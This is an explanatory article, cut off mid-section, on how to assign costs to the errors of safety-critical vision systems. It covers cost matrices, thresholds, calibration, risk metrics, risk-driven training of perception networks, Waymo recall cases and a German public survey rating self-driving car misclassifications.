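# Matching the errors of safety-critical vision systems to human judgements of harm

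## What an error cost is, and the costs that accuracy assumes

A computer vision system takes in images and labels what they show, such as road, pedestrian, aircraft or tumour. All such systems make mistakes, and when their output guides a car or a diagnosis, some mistakes do far more harm than others. Mistaking a shadow for a pedestrian makes a car brake unnecessarily, while mistaking a pedestrian for road may kill someone. An error cost is a number for how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another. Researchers try to obtain these numbers from people's judgements of harm, then use them to choose what a system reports, to train it and to test it. The work draws on machine learning and decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Most of it so far concerns automated driving.

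### From probabilities to a report

Most current vision systems are neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. Such a network outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. In semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class such as road or person to every pixel of an image, it does this for each pixel. *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) uses the Cityscapes collection of street photographs, which has 19 classes, so each pixel gets 19 probabilities that add up to one. A separate rule then picks one class for the pixel.

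*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) separates the same two steps for chest X-rays. A model gives the probability of pneumonia, and a later step turns that probability into advice. The first step estimates a fact, such as how often a patch of grey like this one turns out to be a person. The later step, such as deciding whether to report a person at a probability of 10%, depends on what happens if the report is wrong.

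The usual rule reports the most probable class. Engineers call it argmax or maximum a posteriori (MAP), and a plainer name is the "highest-probability rule". Chan and colleagues also call it the Bayes decision rule. That name can mislead because many writers reserve "Bayes-optimal" for the rule with the lowest expected cost under whatever costs apply.

### Misses and false alarms

A system can fail on any one class in two ways. It can leave out something that is present (a miss, or false negative) or report something that is absent (a false alarm, or false positive). In segmentation, a single wrong pixel is usually both. For example, a person pixel reported as road is a miss for "person" and a false alarm for "road".

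Recall and precision measure these errors. Recall is the share of what is present that the model detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Suppose a photograph contains 1,000 pixels that show a person, and the model labels 1,200 pixels as person, 900 of them correctly. Recall is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, and precision is 900 out of 1,200, or 75%.

Recall is easy to raise if precision does not matter, because a system that labels every pixel "person" misses nobody. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Should AI See?* that a car using such a system would brake for so many imaginary people that it would be impractical. Any imperfect classifier must trade recall against precision, and choosing the balance requires a judgement of how bad each kind of error is, which the two measures do not provide.

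### The cost matrix and the cost-based rule

A cost matrix is a table that records a view of how bad each error is, with a row for each class the model may predict and a column for each class that may be true. The entry c(k,y) is the cost of predicting class k when the true class is y. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal and usually have zero cost. Costs need not be measured in money; Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

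The 2022 paper by Chan and colleagues gives an example in which a system must decide whether part of a picture shows street or a dog. Mistaking the dog for street is twice as bad as mistaking street for a dog.

| | Truly street | Truly dog |
|---|---|---|
| Report street | 0 | 2 |
| Report dog | 1 | 0 |

The network gives street 60% and dog 40%, so the highest-probability rule reports street. The cost-based rule works out the expected cost of each possible report and takes the lowest. In symbols, for an image x, it chooses the k that minimises

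Σ_y c(k,y) p(y|x)

where p(y|x) is the probability of class y given the image and Σ_y means a sum over all the classes. Reporting street has an expected cost of 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Reporting a dog has an expected cost of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6. The system reports a dog, although street is more likely.

Elkan treats a prediction as a decision to act as if a class were true, rather than as a statement of what the system sees. That decision can be right even when the class is improbable. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a very large card payment that is probably legitimate.

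The rule of choosing the lowest expected cost also applies with more than two classes. Suppose a pixel has a 70% probability of being road, 20% of being pole and 10% of being person, and every confusion costs 1 except overlooking a person, which costs 20. Reporting road then has an expected cost of 2.2, pole 2.7 and person 0.9, so the rule picks person, even though it is the least probable of the three.

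The table also grows quickly with the number of classes. Nineteen classes give 19 × 18 = 342 possible confusions, and each needs a number. In 2019 Chan and colleagues wrote two matrices by hand, one self-interested and one public-minded. For the 2022 paper they asked the public in an online survey.

### Accuracy as a choice of costs

A team that reports the most probable class without drawing up a cost matrix is implicitly using one in which all errors cost the same. If every confusion costs λ and correct reports cost nothing, the expected cost of reporting class k is λ times the total probability of the other classes, or λ × (1 − p(k|x)). This is smallest for the class with the largest p(k|x), so minimising expected cost means reporting the most probable class. Chan and colleagues call this equal valuation of errors "robotistic".

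Accuracy, the share of reports that are correct, also deducts the same amount for every error, so the most accurate model is the one with the lowest average cost if all errors cost the same. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, object to accuracy in medicine on this ground, since a missed disease and a needless follow-up are seldom equally bad. Chan and colleagues reviewed the recommendations of German, European and international ethics commissions on autonomous driving and found none that explicitly mentioned the assumption that all errors cost the same.

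In street scenes, equal error costs put people at a disadvantage. When the network is unsure, the highest-probability rule tends to choose classes that are common in the data, and people and traffic signs fill fewer pixels than road and buildings. Wang and Dai (2025) observe in *RankSEG-RMA* that per-pixel accuracy also favours large objects. A distant child may cover fewer pixels than an unimportant error along the edge of a building, so missing the child may lower accuracy less.

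Partly for that reason, researchers usually score segmentation by overlap instead. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area where prediction and truth agree by the area that either covers. The Dice score divides twice the agreed area by the sum of the two areas. Both scores carry implicit costs of their own. In an example from Wang and Dai, an image has two pixels, which have independent chances of 70% and 40% of belonging to the object. The highest-probability rule marks only the first, for an expected Dice score of about 0.607. Marking both gives 0.64. (The paper prints 0.827, but adding up the four possible truths gives 0.64, and the order is the same.) Dice thus favours marking the second pixel even though it is more likely than not to be empty. Under a fixed cost matrix, that would make sense only if a miss cost at least one and a half times as much as a false alarm. The implied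 cut-off also varies from image to image, and it depends on the geometry of overlap, not on harm.

### The threshold with two classes

Often only one question matters, such as whether a person is present. Let p be the probability that one is. Reporting a person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the false-alarm cost. Reporting nobody has an expected cost of p × the miss cost. The first is no greater than the second when p is at or above

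threshold = false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost).

For the dog, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%, and the network's 40% is above it. The threshold depends only on the cost ratio, which is the miss cost divided by the false-alarm cost, because dividing the formula's numerator and denominator by the false-alarm cost gives 1 / (1 + cost ratio).

| Cost ratio | Report when the probability is at least |
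|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

The top row is the highest-probability rule, which *On the Relaxation of Conditional Independence Assumption for Image Segmentation* (2026) describes as the traditional approach to segmentation. The row for 99 matches an example from Autor and colleagues, who suppose that, according to medical ethics, missing a case of pneumonia has 99 times the cost of a false diagnosis. A doctor who accepts that ratio should want to be alerted to every patient with at least a 1% chance of the disease.

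Only relative costs matter here. Multiplying the whole matrix by any positive number changes the unit but not the decisions. Adding a constant to every entry, or to a single column, also leaves the decisions unchanged, because it raises the cost of every possible report by the same amount for a given true class. Correct reports can therefore have zero cost even when the situation itself is dangerous. A child in the road is dangerous whether or not the camera recognises the child, and the matrix needs to include only the extra harm from an error.

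Costs measured from inconsistent baselines can lead to the right decisions but give the wrong totals. Elkan criticises the matrix that came with a widely used set of German loan records. It assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. Refusing a loan leaves the bank's money unchanged whoever the customer is, so both refusals should have the same cost. The error doesn't affect single decisions, because the faulty matrix and a corrected one differ by a constant in the column for one type of customer, and both favour lending when the chance of default is below one in six. But it does affect totals. A bank with one case of each of the four outcomes is 8 units worse off than a bank that lends to four customers who all repay, while the matrix gives a difference of 6. Similarly, a vision team that uses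 different baselines for cases with and without a pedestrian can still compare two systems on the same images, but not one system's total cost on two sets of images with different numbers of pedestrians.

### Where the rule comes from

The reasoning is much older than neural networks. Flores and colleagues trace it to the decision theory of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer independently derived the threshold in medicine. They showed that a doctor should treat a patient who may be ill when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H is the net harm of treating the healthy. This is the formula above, with B as the miss cost and H as the false-alarm cost.

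Their later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), gives the doctor a third choice, ordering a test first, and so has two thresholds. Much of the machine-learning work dropped that third choice. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises traditional cost-sensitive methods for forcing an answer in every case. The arithmetic doesn't require this. A designer could add a row to the matrix for "unsure, slow down", with its own costs.

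In 1999, Pedro Domingos published MetaCost, a general method for making classifiers sensitive to costs. Elkan's 2001 paper became the standard statement of the theory of cost-sensitive learning. It recommends training a classifier on the data as given, then combining its estimated probabilities with the costs to make decisions.

### Calibration

That advice works only if the network's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match actual frequencies. Of all the pixels to which a calibrated network gives a 10% chance of "person", one in ten shows a person.

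Suppose the cost ratio is 19, so that missing a person costs 19, a false alarm costs 1, and the threshold for reporting a person is 5%. If an overconfident network gives 2% to a group of pixels where people in fact appear 10% of the time, the system doesn't report a person. The true expected cost of that decision is 0.10 × 19 = 1.9 per pixel, against 0.9 for reporting one. Under the highest-probability rule, the network's error would not change the decision, since 2% and 10% are both far below 50%. Unequal costs therefore make decisions depend on the accuracy of small probabilities, which may not have needed checking before.

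Networks are not reliably calibrated. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) says that modern networks tend to be overconfident. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) reports that segmentation models can be accurate and still give unreliable probabilities, especially near the edges of objects and on images unlike the training data. Its formal definition of calibration covers only the most probable class, requiring that a class reported at 80% be correct 80% of the time. A cost-based rule also needs reliable probabilities for less likely classes, such as the person in the earlier example, which had the lowest probability of the three.

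Flores and colleagues show that, for a single fixed threshold, probabilities only need to fall on the correct side of it, because errors that don't move a probability across the threshold change no decision. They also warn against treating calibration as a sign of skill. If people fill 1% of all pixels, a model that gives every pixel a 1% probability of showing a person is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding people.

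### Valuing outcomes and disliking risk

The cost-based rule compares systems by their average cost, which doesn't show how the costs are spread. Suppose one system always incurs a cost of 1, and another incurs no cost 99% of the time and a cost of 100 the other 1%. Both have an expected cost of 1, but many people would prefer the first. They may agree with everyone else about how bad the outcome with a cost of 100 is, and just dislike risking it.

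In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) separate assigning a cost to each outcome from the later step of choosing a risk metric, which reduces the distribution of costs to a single number. They imagine a licensing agency that asks a robot's owner for a deposit against whatever the robot may do. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the expected cost, and a maximally cautious one would ask for the worst-case cost. Neither metric suits a car, because few passengers would be reassured that it does not crash on average, and a car that had to rule out every crash could not be driven.

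Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the two. It is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. For the worst 5%, the steady system's CVaR is 1. The worst 5% of the risky system's outcomes consists of the 1% that cost 100 and another 4% that cost nothing, so its CVaR is (1 × 100 + 4 × 0) / 5 = 20.

| | Expected cost | CVaR, worst 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
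| 1% chance of 100 | 1 | 20 | 100 |

The other 4% takes some care. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, offer a shorthand in a footnote: the average of all costs at or above the cut-off that marks the worst 5%. In this example the cut-off is zero, because 99% of outcomes cost nothing, so the shorthand takes in every outcome and gives 1. Counting only costs strictly above the cut-off gives 100. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, settled the matter with a definition that splits the block of identical outcomes at the cut-off and counts only as much of it as the 5% needs, which yields 20. The main definition in the robotics survey agrees with theirs. Lumps of this kind are normal in safety work, where most trips end with no harm at all. (Finance writers often label the same quantity by the other 95%.)

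Philosophers disagree about whether attitudes to risk are really separate from the values given to outcomes. On the orthodox view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* identifies as expected utility theory, a rational person maximises average utility, and any caution must already be reflected in the values given to the outcomes. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues instead for treating utilities, probabilities and attitudes to risk separately. Stefánsson and Bradley note that theories with a separate function for risk fit the intuition that disliking risk differs from disliking an outcome. Engineers can follow the orthodox view by inflating the costs of disasters until the system behaves cautiously enough, but Majumdar and Pavone call this "cost function hacking" and warn that it can produce irrational behaviour.

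The dispute matters in practice when designers collect error costs from people. Someone who rates running over a pedestrian at 100 and a needless stop at 1 may mean only that the first is a hundred times worse, or may have raised the figure out of dread of a rare catastrophe. In the second case, applying CVaR to the answer counts that dread twice.

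## Working out what harm an error leads to

An error cost combines a forecast of what the error will cause with a judgement of how bad that would be. The forecast is a matter of fact, which crash records, physics and simulation can test. The judgement is a matter of value, and two people with all the same facts may still disagree about it. Written out, the cost of reporting class k when the truth is y, in a situation s, is

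c(k,y,s) = Σ_o P(o | k,y,s) v(o)

where o runs over the possible outcomes, such as a collision or a needless stop, P is the probability of each outcome and v is how bad it is. As before, only harm beyond what a correct report would have led to needs to count.

Suppose a car's vision system labels a pedestrian as road. If the pedestrian is 60 metres away, the system will have many more chances to correct the mistake, and the probability of a collision might be 0.1%. At 15 metres it might be 40%. Someone who rates the harm of a collision at 1,000 would then rate the expected harm of the error at 1 at 60 metres and 400 at 15 metres. If two people rate "pedestrian mistaken for road" at 1 and 400, they may agree about how bad a collision is but have imagined the pedestrian at different distances. They may also have imagined the same situation and disagree about how bad a collision is. The ratings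 alone don't show which disagreement it is, and better data on braking distances would help only with the first.

### Two Waymo recalls

On 21 May 2024 a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, while pulling over at low speed. The car had no passengers, and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles and explained the defect to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists four conditions that together made such a crash possible: the perception system gave the pole a "low damage score"; the pole stood within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge around it on the map; it lay in the car's intended path; and there were no other objects near it that the car would avoid.

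The software probably labelled the pole correctly. According to *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a blog about the safety of autonomous systems, it detected the pole and classified it as a utility pole, but this is the blogger's reconstruction, and Waymo's filing neither confirms nor contradicts it. If the reconstruction is correct, a cost matrix would have recorded no error.

Waymo did not explain in the filing how its software calculates a damage score. A low score could result from a bad forecast, if the software predicted that hitting the pole would do little damage, or from a bad valuation, if it predicted the damage correctly but gave it too little weight. The remedy doesn't show which error occurred. Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and added hard road edges around them to the map. The map change alone would have removed one of the four conditions, so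 the same low score would no longer have led to this crash.

The second recall involves priorities more openly. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they passed between the cones that closed off a lane. In the amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives the possible causes as failing to recognise the zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Better recognition of cones would not correct a planner that puts avoiding a lesser danger ahead of staying out of the closed lane. Waymo's remedy was therefore new software that both recognises construction zones better and gives them more priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one.

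The filing doesn't show how many of the 13 events had each cause, but later events suggest that recognition remained a problem. Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes another 11 times between 1 October and 9 November 2026, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the next recall in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. In eight of these cases, the software failed to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or works vehicles. Nobody was hurt, but California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

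A recall from May 2026 is a clearer case of good detection followed by a bad response. Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping.

### One confusion, many costs

A cost matrix has a single entry for a pedestrian reported as road, wherever the pedestrian is. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure the effort that avoiding a crash would take. For a stationary object straight ahead, their equations reduce to

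braking needed = v² / (2(R − vt))

where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. The table applies this to four misses of the same object, with the severity grades that Kaul and colleagues use.

| Speed | Distance | Braking needed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | 80 m | 1.5 m/s² | Safe |
| 54 km/h | 40 m | 3.2 m/s² | Moderate |
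| 54 km/h | 20 m | 7.3 m/s² | Imminent |
| 27 km/h | 20 m | 1.6 m/s² | Safe |

Halving the speed helps about as much as quadrupling the distance. For false alarms, duration matters too, so Kaul and colleagues multiply the average braking a phantom object requires by how long it lasts. In one recorded street scene, a phantom that required gentle braking for 12 seconds scored 17.5 metres per second of lost speed. Another required braking more than four times as hard but lasted only 1.5 seconds, and scored 9.5.

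Across three detection systems and two collections of recorded drives, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. The true share of harmless errors is probably higher, because the method's collision check ignores lanes. In one of the collections, about 90% of the missed cars that the method graded critical were outside the vehicle's path.

The harm from an error also depends on the kind of road. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) compares how the same probability of perception failure affects safety in different places. For a fast car, a failure reduces safety more on the open road than at an intersection, while for a slow car it reduces safety more at an intersection.

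The car's planned motion can matter more than all of this. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) rate even a gross failure as low risk if it doesn't affect the safety of the planned motion, and a seemingly trivial failure as high risk if it severely affects the plan. For example, mistaking a parked lorry for a building is a bad recognition error, but it adds no risk if the car would pass either one at the same distance.

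A matrix that captured all this would have too many entries for people to rate. Splitting each of the 342 confusions between 19 street classes by just five distances and five speeds would give 8,550 entries, before accounting for duration or plans. The practical alternative is to calculate the consequences and ask people only about the outcomes.

### Treating errors as actions

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, worked out a way to do the calculation. They tried it in simulation on a motor that must keep a pendulum upright using camera images and an aircraft that must spot and avoid another aircraft.

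In both, a network turns images into an estimate of the true state s, such as the pendulum's angle and rate of turn, and a controller acts on that estimate. Corso and colleagues take the controller as given and analyse the errors with a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. They treat the perception error ε as the action, in place of the controller's usual actions. An error of ε in state s makes the controller respond to s + ε instead of s, and the simulation continues from the state that results. Existing methods for finding the long-run harm from an action can then be applied to an error.

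The calculation needs a model of how often each error occurs in each state. For the pendulum, Corso and colleagues assumed random noise. For the aircraft, they ran an ordinary detector on 10,000 simulated images and recorded when it missed the other plane. The calculation also needs a harm score for each outcome. The pendulum's score is its angle from vertical at the end of a 20-step episode, and the aircraft's score rises as the vertical gap between the planes shrinks. A computer then works backwards from the end to find the full distribution of later harm scores for every combination of state and error.

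Conditional value at risk (CVaR) reduces each distribution to one number, the risk function ρ(s,ε), by averaging the worst outcomes. A setting α fixes the fraction of outcomes averaged, 1 − α, so a higher α means more caution. Corso and colleagues use CVaR because they are estimating errors for a network they have not yet trained, and its real errors may differ from their estimates. Their α therefore mainly allows for uncertainty about those errors, not for the public's dislike of risk. A designer who also wanted to reflect people's dread of rare disasters would have to justify that separately.

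The direction of an error can matter more than its size. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side. If the network reports 0.4, the controller pushes the pendulum back towards upright. If the network reports 0, the controller does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. Both errors are 0.2 radians, and mean squared error, the usual measure for training such a network, penalises them equally.

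Corso and colleagues use the risk function in two ways. One is to add it to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

new loss = ordinary loss + λρ(s, ŝ − s)

where ŝ is the network's estimate and λ sets the weight of the risk term. The ordinary loss pushes all errors towards zero, while the risk term pushes those that remain in the safer direction. The other use is to choose training images. Each state gets a weight

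w(s) = max_ε ρ(s,ε) − ρ(s,0)

which is the risk of the worst possible error minus the risk with no error, and states with larger weights supply more of the images. If a crash is certain whatever the network reports, the risk is high but the weight is zero. For the aircraft, the weights are highest when there is just enough time to climb or descend out of danger, provided that the detector reports the other plane.

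### What the training achieved

Corso and colleagues measured the average time before the pendulum tipped past 45 degrees, in runs of at most 500 steps. With 10,000 noisy training examples, adding the risk term raised the average from 234 steps to 492. In a separate test with 50 examples, choosing them by weight raised the average from 152 steps to the full 500 in all five trials.

Those figures come from the best of five caution settings. At the most cautious setting, the averages were 391 and 273 steps, and the trials varied so much that 273 is not clearly better than its baseline of 152. Corso and colleagues suggest that the cause is excessive pessimism. If the calculation always assumes the worst, every state seems to lead to failure, whether or not the system perceives it accurately.

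The aircraft test used 1,000 simulated encounters that would all have ended in a near-collision, passing within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally, if the aircraft took no action. Adding the risk term alone reduced near-collisions slightly. Choosing the training images by weight, which showed the network more of the situations in which a miss matters, reduced them by 33%, and using both methods reduced them by 37%. With three trials per method, the gap between 33% and 37% is weak evidence that the risk term adds much.

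The detector's ordinary scores hardly changed, with precision going from 0.78 to 0.79 and recall from 0.38 to 0.39. A team comparing the two detectors on those measures would have had little reason to prefer the safer one. The steady precision also makes it unlikely that the new detector had just become more likely to report aircraft in general, which would probably have brought more false alarms. It still missed most of the planes in the test images, but it missed fewer of the ones that were most important to report.

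### Testing the assumptions

Corso and colleagues give false alarms no collision penalty, reasoning that they make a flight less efficient without making a collision more likely. Their simulation guarantees this because it contains only two aircraft, so a climb to avoid a phantom aircraft can't lead to a collision with a third. If false alarms carried no penalty at all, the threshold would be zero and the detector would report an aircraft in every image. The ordinary loss prevents this because it still penalises false alarms. In effect, λ sets how heavily misses are penalised relative to false alarms, although nobody chose its value for that purpose.

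Unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Luong (2026) include unnecessary braking in their measure of harm. They ran the same detector at low and high resolution and checked whether the higher resolution led to better driving decisions. Where it led to worse ones, unnecessary braking accounted for 73% to 96% of the added harm in their main braking tests. In a larger test on 850 recorded scenes, braking too little accounted for 60% of the added harm, so a measure of harm can't safely leave out either kind of error.

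The same experiments test the assumption of a fixed controller. In the larger test, the sharper detector changed the measured harm in 2,893 of 34,149 frames and increased it in 47% of those. In one frame it detected a bus that the less sharp version had missed but put it in the wrong position, so the controller braked hard for a bus that was not in the way. Pham Cong and Luong repeated the analysis with 14 weightings of the harms, and the share of changes that increased harm stayed between 45% and 49%, so the pattern depends little on how the outcomes are valued.

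They also compared two driving systems that received the same detections. The sharper detector affected both systems in 79 frames, and in 40 of those it helped one and harmed the other. An error calculated to be harmful with one controller may therefore be helpful with another, and an update to the planning software can make a whole set of harm estimates out of date. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) instead treats the perception errors as given and designs the controller to tolerate them.

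The third weak point is the simulated world, in which Corso and colleagues' aircraft fly in straight lines and meet nearly head-on. Their model also draws each error afresh from the current state, whereas real failures can persist. Kaul and colleagues describe a detector that missed a car almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover systems that combine observations over time, yet this kind of memory can determine whether an error does any harm. Tiền Phong reported that in another of Waymo's November 2026 recalls, a car had correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic, but when passing vehicles hid the officer from view, it drove on and hit another vehicle. If the software had retained the officer's signal, losing sight of the officer would have done no harm.

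Judging an error by its effect on the very next decision avoids a long simulation, but may not predict later effects well. Pham Cong and Luong simulated 70 cases where the choice of detector changed the safety score over the next eight seconds. The immediate effect was in the same direction as the eight-second effect in 57% of them, which is not distinguishable from chance.

### Later methods, and where the values come in

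*Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) uses trial and error in a driving simulator instead of calculating an error's harm in advance. The detector feeds a controller, the simulator plays out the result, and four rules score it for collisions, insufficient clearance, unnecessary braking and lack of progress. Training then favours the detections that led to fewer violations. This works even if the controller is a black box, and the retrained detectors drove more safely in simulation than the originals. Fan and colleagues assume that the controller would break no rules if perception were perfect, and infer that better perception improves safety, but Pham Cong and Luong's results are evidence against that inference.

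Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026), in *Estimate, Don't Imitate*, weight each error by how much it changes the action of a fixed controller. The penalty for an error e is roughly eᵀJᵀJe, where J is the matrix of rates at which the action changes with each part of the estimate. Training begins with plain accuracy and gradually shifts to this measure, because J is informative only when the estimate is already close to the truth. In a simulated task where a robot arm tilts a tray to roll two balls to their targets, success rose from 29% to 64%. On a physical arm, the success rate was 76%. The measure does not account for harm, so failing to swerve and swerving needlessly receive the same penalty if each differs from the right action by the same amount.

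Other recent work calculates risk from geometry. *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) trains a drone's vision on a collision risk calculated from how soon and how closely each obstacle will pass. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, leave the network unchanged. While the car is driving, their software works out which true states could have produced the network's estimate and passes the riskiest of them to the controller. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended unsafely, this kept the car safe in 33, and the corrected journeys took 2.8% longer on average.

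All these methods calculate consequences, and engineers supply any value judgements they need. Fan and colleagues took their rules from a framework that also ranks rules by importance, but left the ranking out. In Corso and colleagues' aircraft test, the penalty is 150 minus the vertical gap in metres when the planes lose horizontal separation. A direct hit therefore scores 150 and a pass at 50 metres scores 100, which makes a mid-air collision only one and a half times as bad as a near miss, a ratio few pilots or passengers would accept. Changing the formula would be easy, since the risk calculation took under ten seconds on one processor and retraining the detector took about 11 hours. Better value judgements would have to come from people, who could rate collisions and near misses without predicting what a detector's mistake will lead to.

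## Asking people to put numbers on errors

The most direct way to get error costs from people is to ask for them. For their 2022 paper, *What Should AI See?*, Chan and colleagues ran an online survey in Germany. Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 people gave 5,045 answers about mistakes that a self-driving car might make in a street scene. The researchers then ran a segmentation network with the resulting costs to see what it would detect. They take no position on whether real cars should use these costs, and treat the survey as an experiment in consulting the public.

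### The sliders

Each question showed a photograph from the Cityscapes collection with one object marked in red. Nobody could rate all 342 confusions between the 19 classes, so Chan and colleagues merged the classes into six groups. They left out sky because failing to detect it endangers no one.

| Group | Classes in it |
|---|---|
| Road ("driveable") | road |
| Pavement ("nondriveable") | pavement, terrain |
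| Fixed objects ("static") | building, wall, fence, pole, vegetation |
| Signs ("info") | traffic light, traffic sign |
| People ("human") | person, rider |
| Vehicles ("dynamic") | car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle |

Six groups give 30 possible confusions. If the marked object was a pedestrian, for example, the participant set five sliders, one for each group that the car might report instead. Each slider had seven positions, from 1 to 1,000,000 in powers of ten. The numbers meant "times as serious as mistaking a car for a bus", and some also had labels: 10 was "nearly harmless", 100 "fairly harmless" and 1,000,000 "fatal".

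The software randomly assigned each participant to one of two points of view, which they kept throughout. Some imagined being a passenger in the self-driving car (2,744 answers), and the others imagined being a road user outside it (2,301 answers).

Each answer fills in one column of the cost matrix. When the marked object is a person, the five ratings are costs of missing people. The costs of false alarms come from other questions, such as one that marks a stretch of road and includes a slider for reporting it as a person. The threshold for reporting a person depends on the ratio between these two kinds of cost, but respondents never rated both on the same screen.

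### What people answered

The appendix to the paper codes the slider positions from 0 to 6, and Chan and colleagues average these codes. A rating of 1 and a rating of 1,000,000 therefore average to 1,000, not to about 500,000. (Other ways of averaging would give different costs.)

Participants rated mistaking a person for road as the worst error. On average, the passenger group rated it 10^4.74 (about 55,000) times as serious as mistaking a car for a bus. The outside group's average was about six times higher, at 10^5.51 (about 324,000). The outside group also rated mistaking a vehicle for road as much more serious than the passenger group did, at 10^4.71 against 10^3.97. The two groups' averages for most other errors were close.

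The gap between women and men was wider. For a person reported as road, women averaged 10^5.65 and men 10^4.60, a factor of 11. Women's average was higher than men's for every confusion involving people, both misses and false alarms.

The scale stops at 6, which probably hides some of the disagreement. Answers were whole numbers, so an average of 5.51 means that at least 51% of them were 6. For women the figure is at least 65%. Anyone who thought the error was worse than a 6 could not record that, so the outside group's true average could be higher, and further from the passengers' average.

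Chan and colleagues also measured the distance between whole matrices by adding up the differences between their entries. The distance was 4.02 between passengers and outside road users, and 3.64 between women and men (the paper's text gives 3.69, but the matrix adds up to 3.64). It was 14.40 between the matrix for all participants and a matrix of equal costs, which the highest-probability rule assumes. On this measure, the groups differed from each other much less than participants as a whole differed from that rule.

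### Testing the differences by shuffling

Two groups of people will give somewhat different averages even if their views are the same. To find out whether chance could explain the differences, Chan and colleagues calculated

F = variance between groups / variance within groups

where the top line adds up the squared distances between each group's averages and the overall averages, across all 30 confusions. They then mixed up the group labels at random, calculated F again, and repeated this a million times. If the labels don't matter, the real F should look like an ordinary member of the shuffled set.

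For the two points of view, 0.52% of the shuffled values were larger than the real one, and for women and men, none were. These percentages are the probability of a difference this large arising by chance if the groups do not differ. The paper makes the common mistake of describing them as the probability that the groups do not differ.

The test has a more serious weakness. The researchers describe shuffling the group labels of individual answers, and the formula in their appendix numbers the answers without recording who gave them. The average participant gave almost ten answers. Someone who pushes every slider to the right on the first question will probably do so on the next nine, so ten answers from one person contain less information than ten answers from ten people. Shuffling single answers scatters each person's habits across both groups, which makes the shuffled averages too similar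 and the real F look more unusual than it is.

The size of the problem depends on how consistent each person's answers are. If everyone gave ten answers and the correlation between two answers from the same person were 0.3, the variance of a group's average would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what the test assumes. A correction of that size could easily turn 0.52% into an unremarkable result. The gender difference could withstand a larger correction, but we can't tell how much larger without the data. Shuffling people instead of individual answers, so that each person's answers stay together, would fix the problem.

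The software assigned the points of view at random, so a real difference between those groups must come from the instruction to imagine being inside or outside the car. Since gender was not assigned, a difference between the women and men in the survey may partly or wholly reflect differences in age, occupation or familiarity with the technology.

### What the costs did to a network

Chan and colleagues took DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network that Nvidia had already trained, and replaced only its last step, the highest-probability rule, with the cost-based rule. They ran it once with each group's costs on the Cityscapes validation images, which were not part of its training data.

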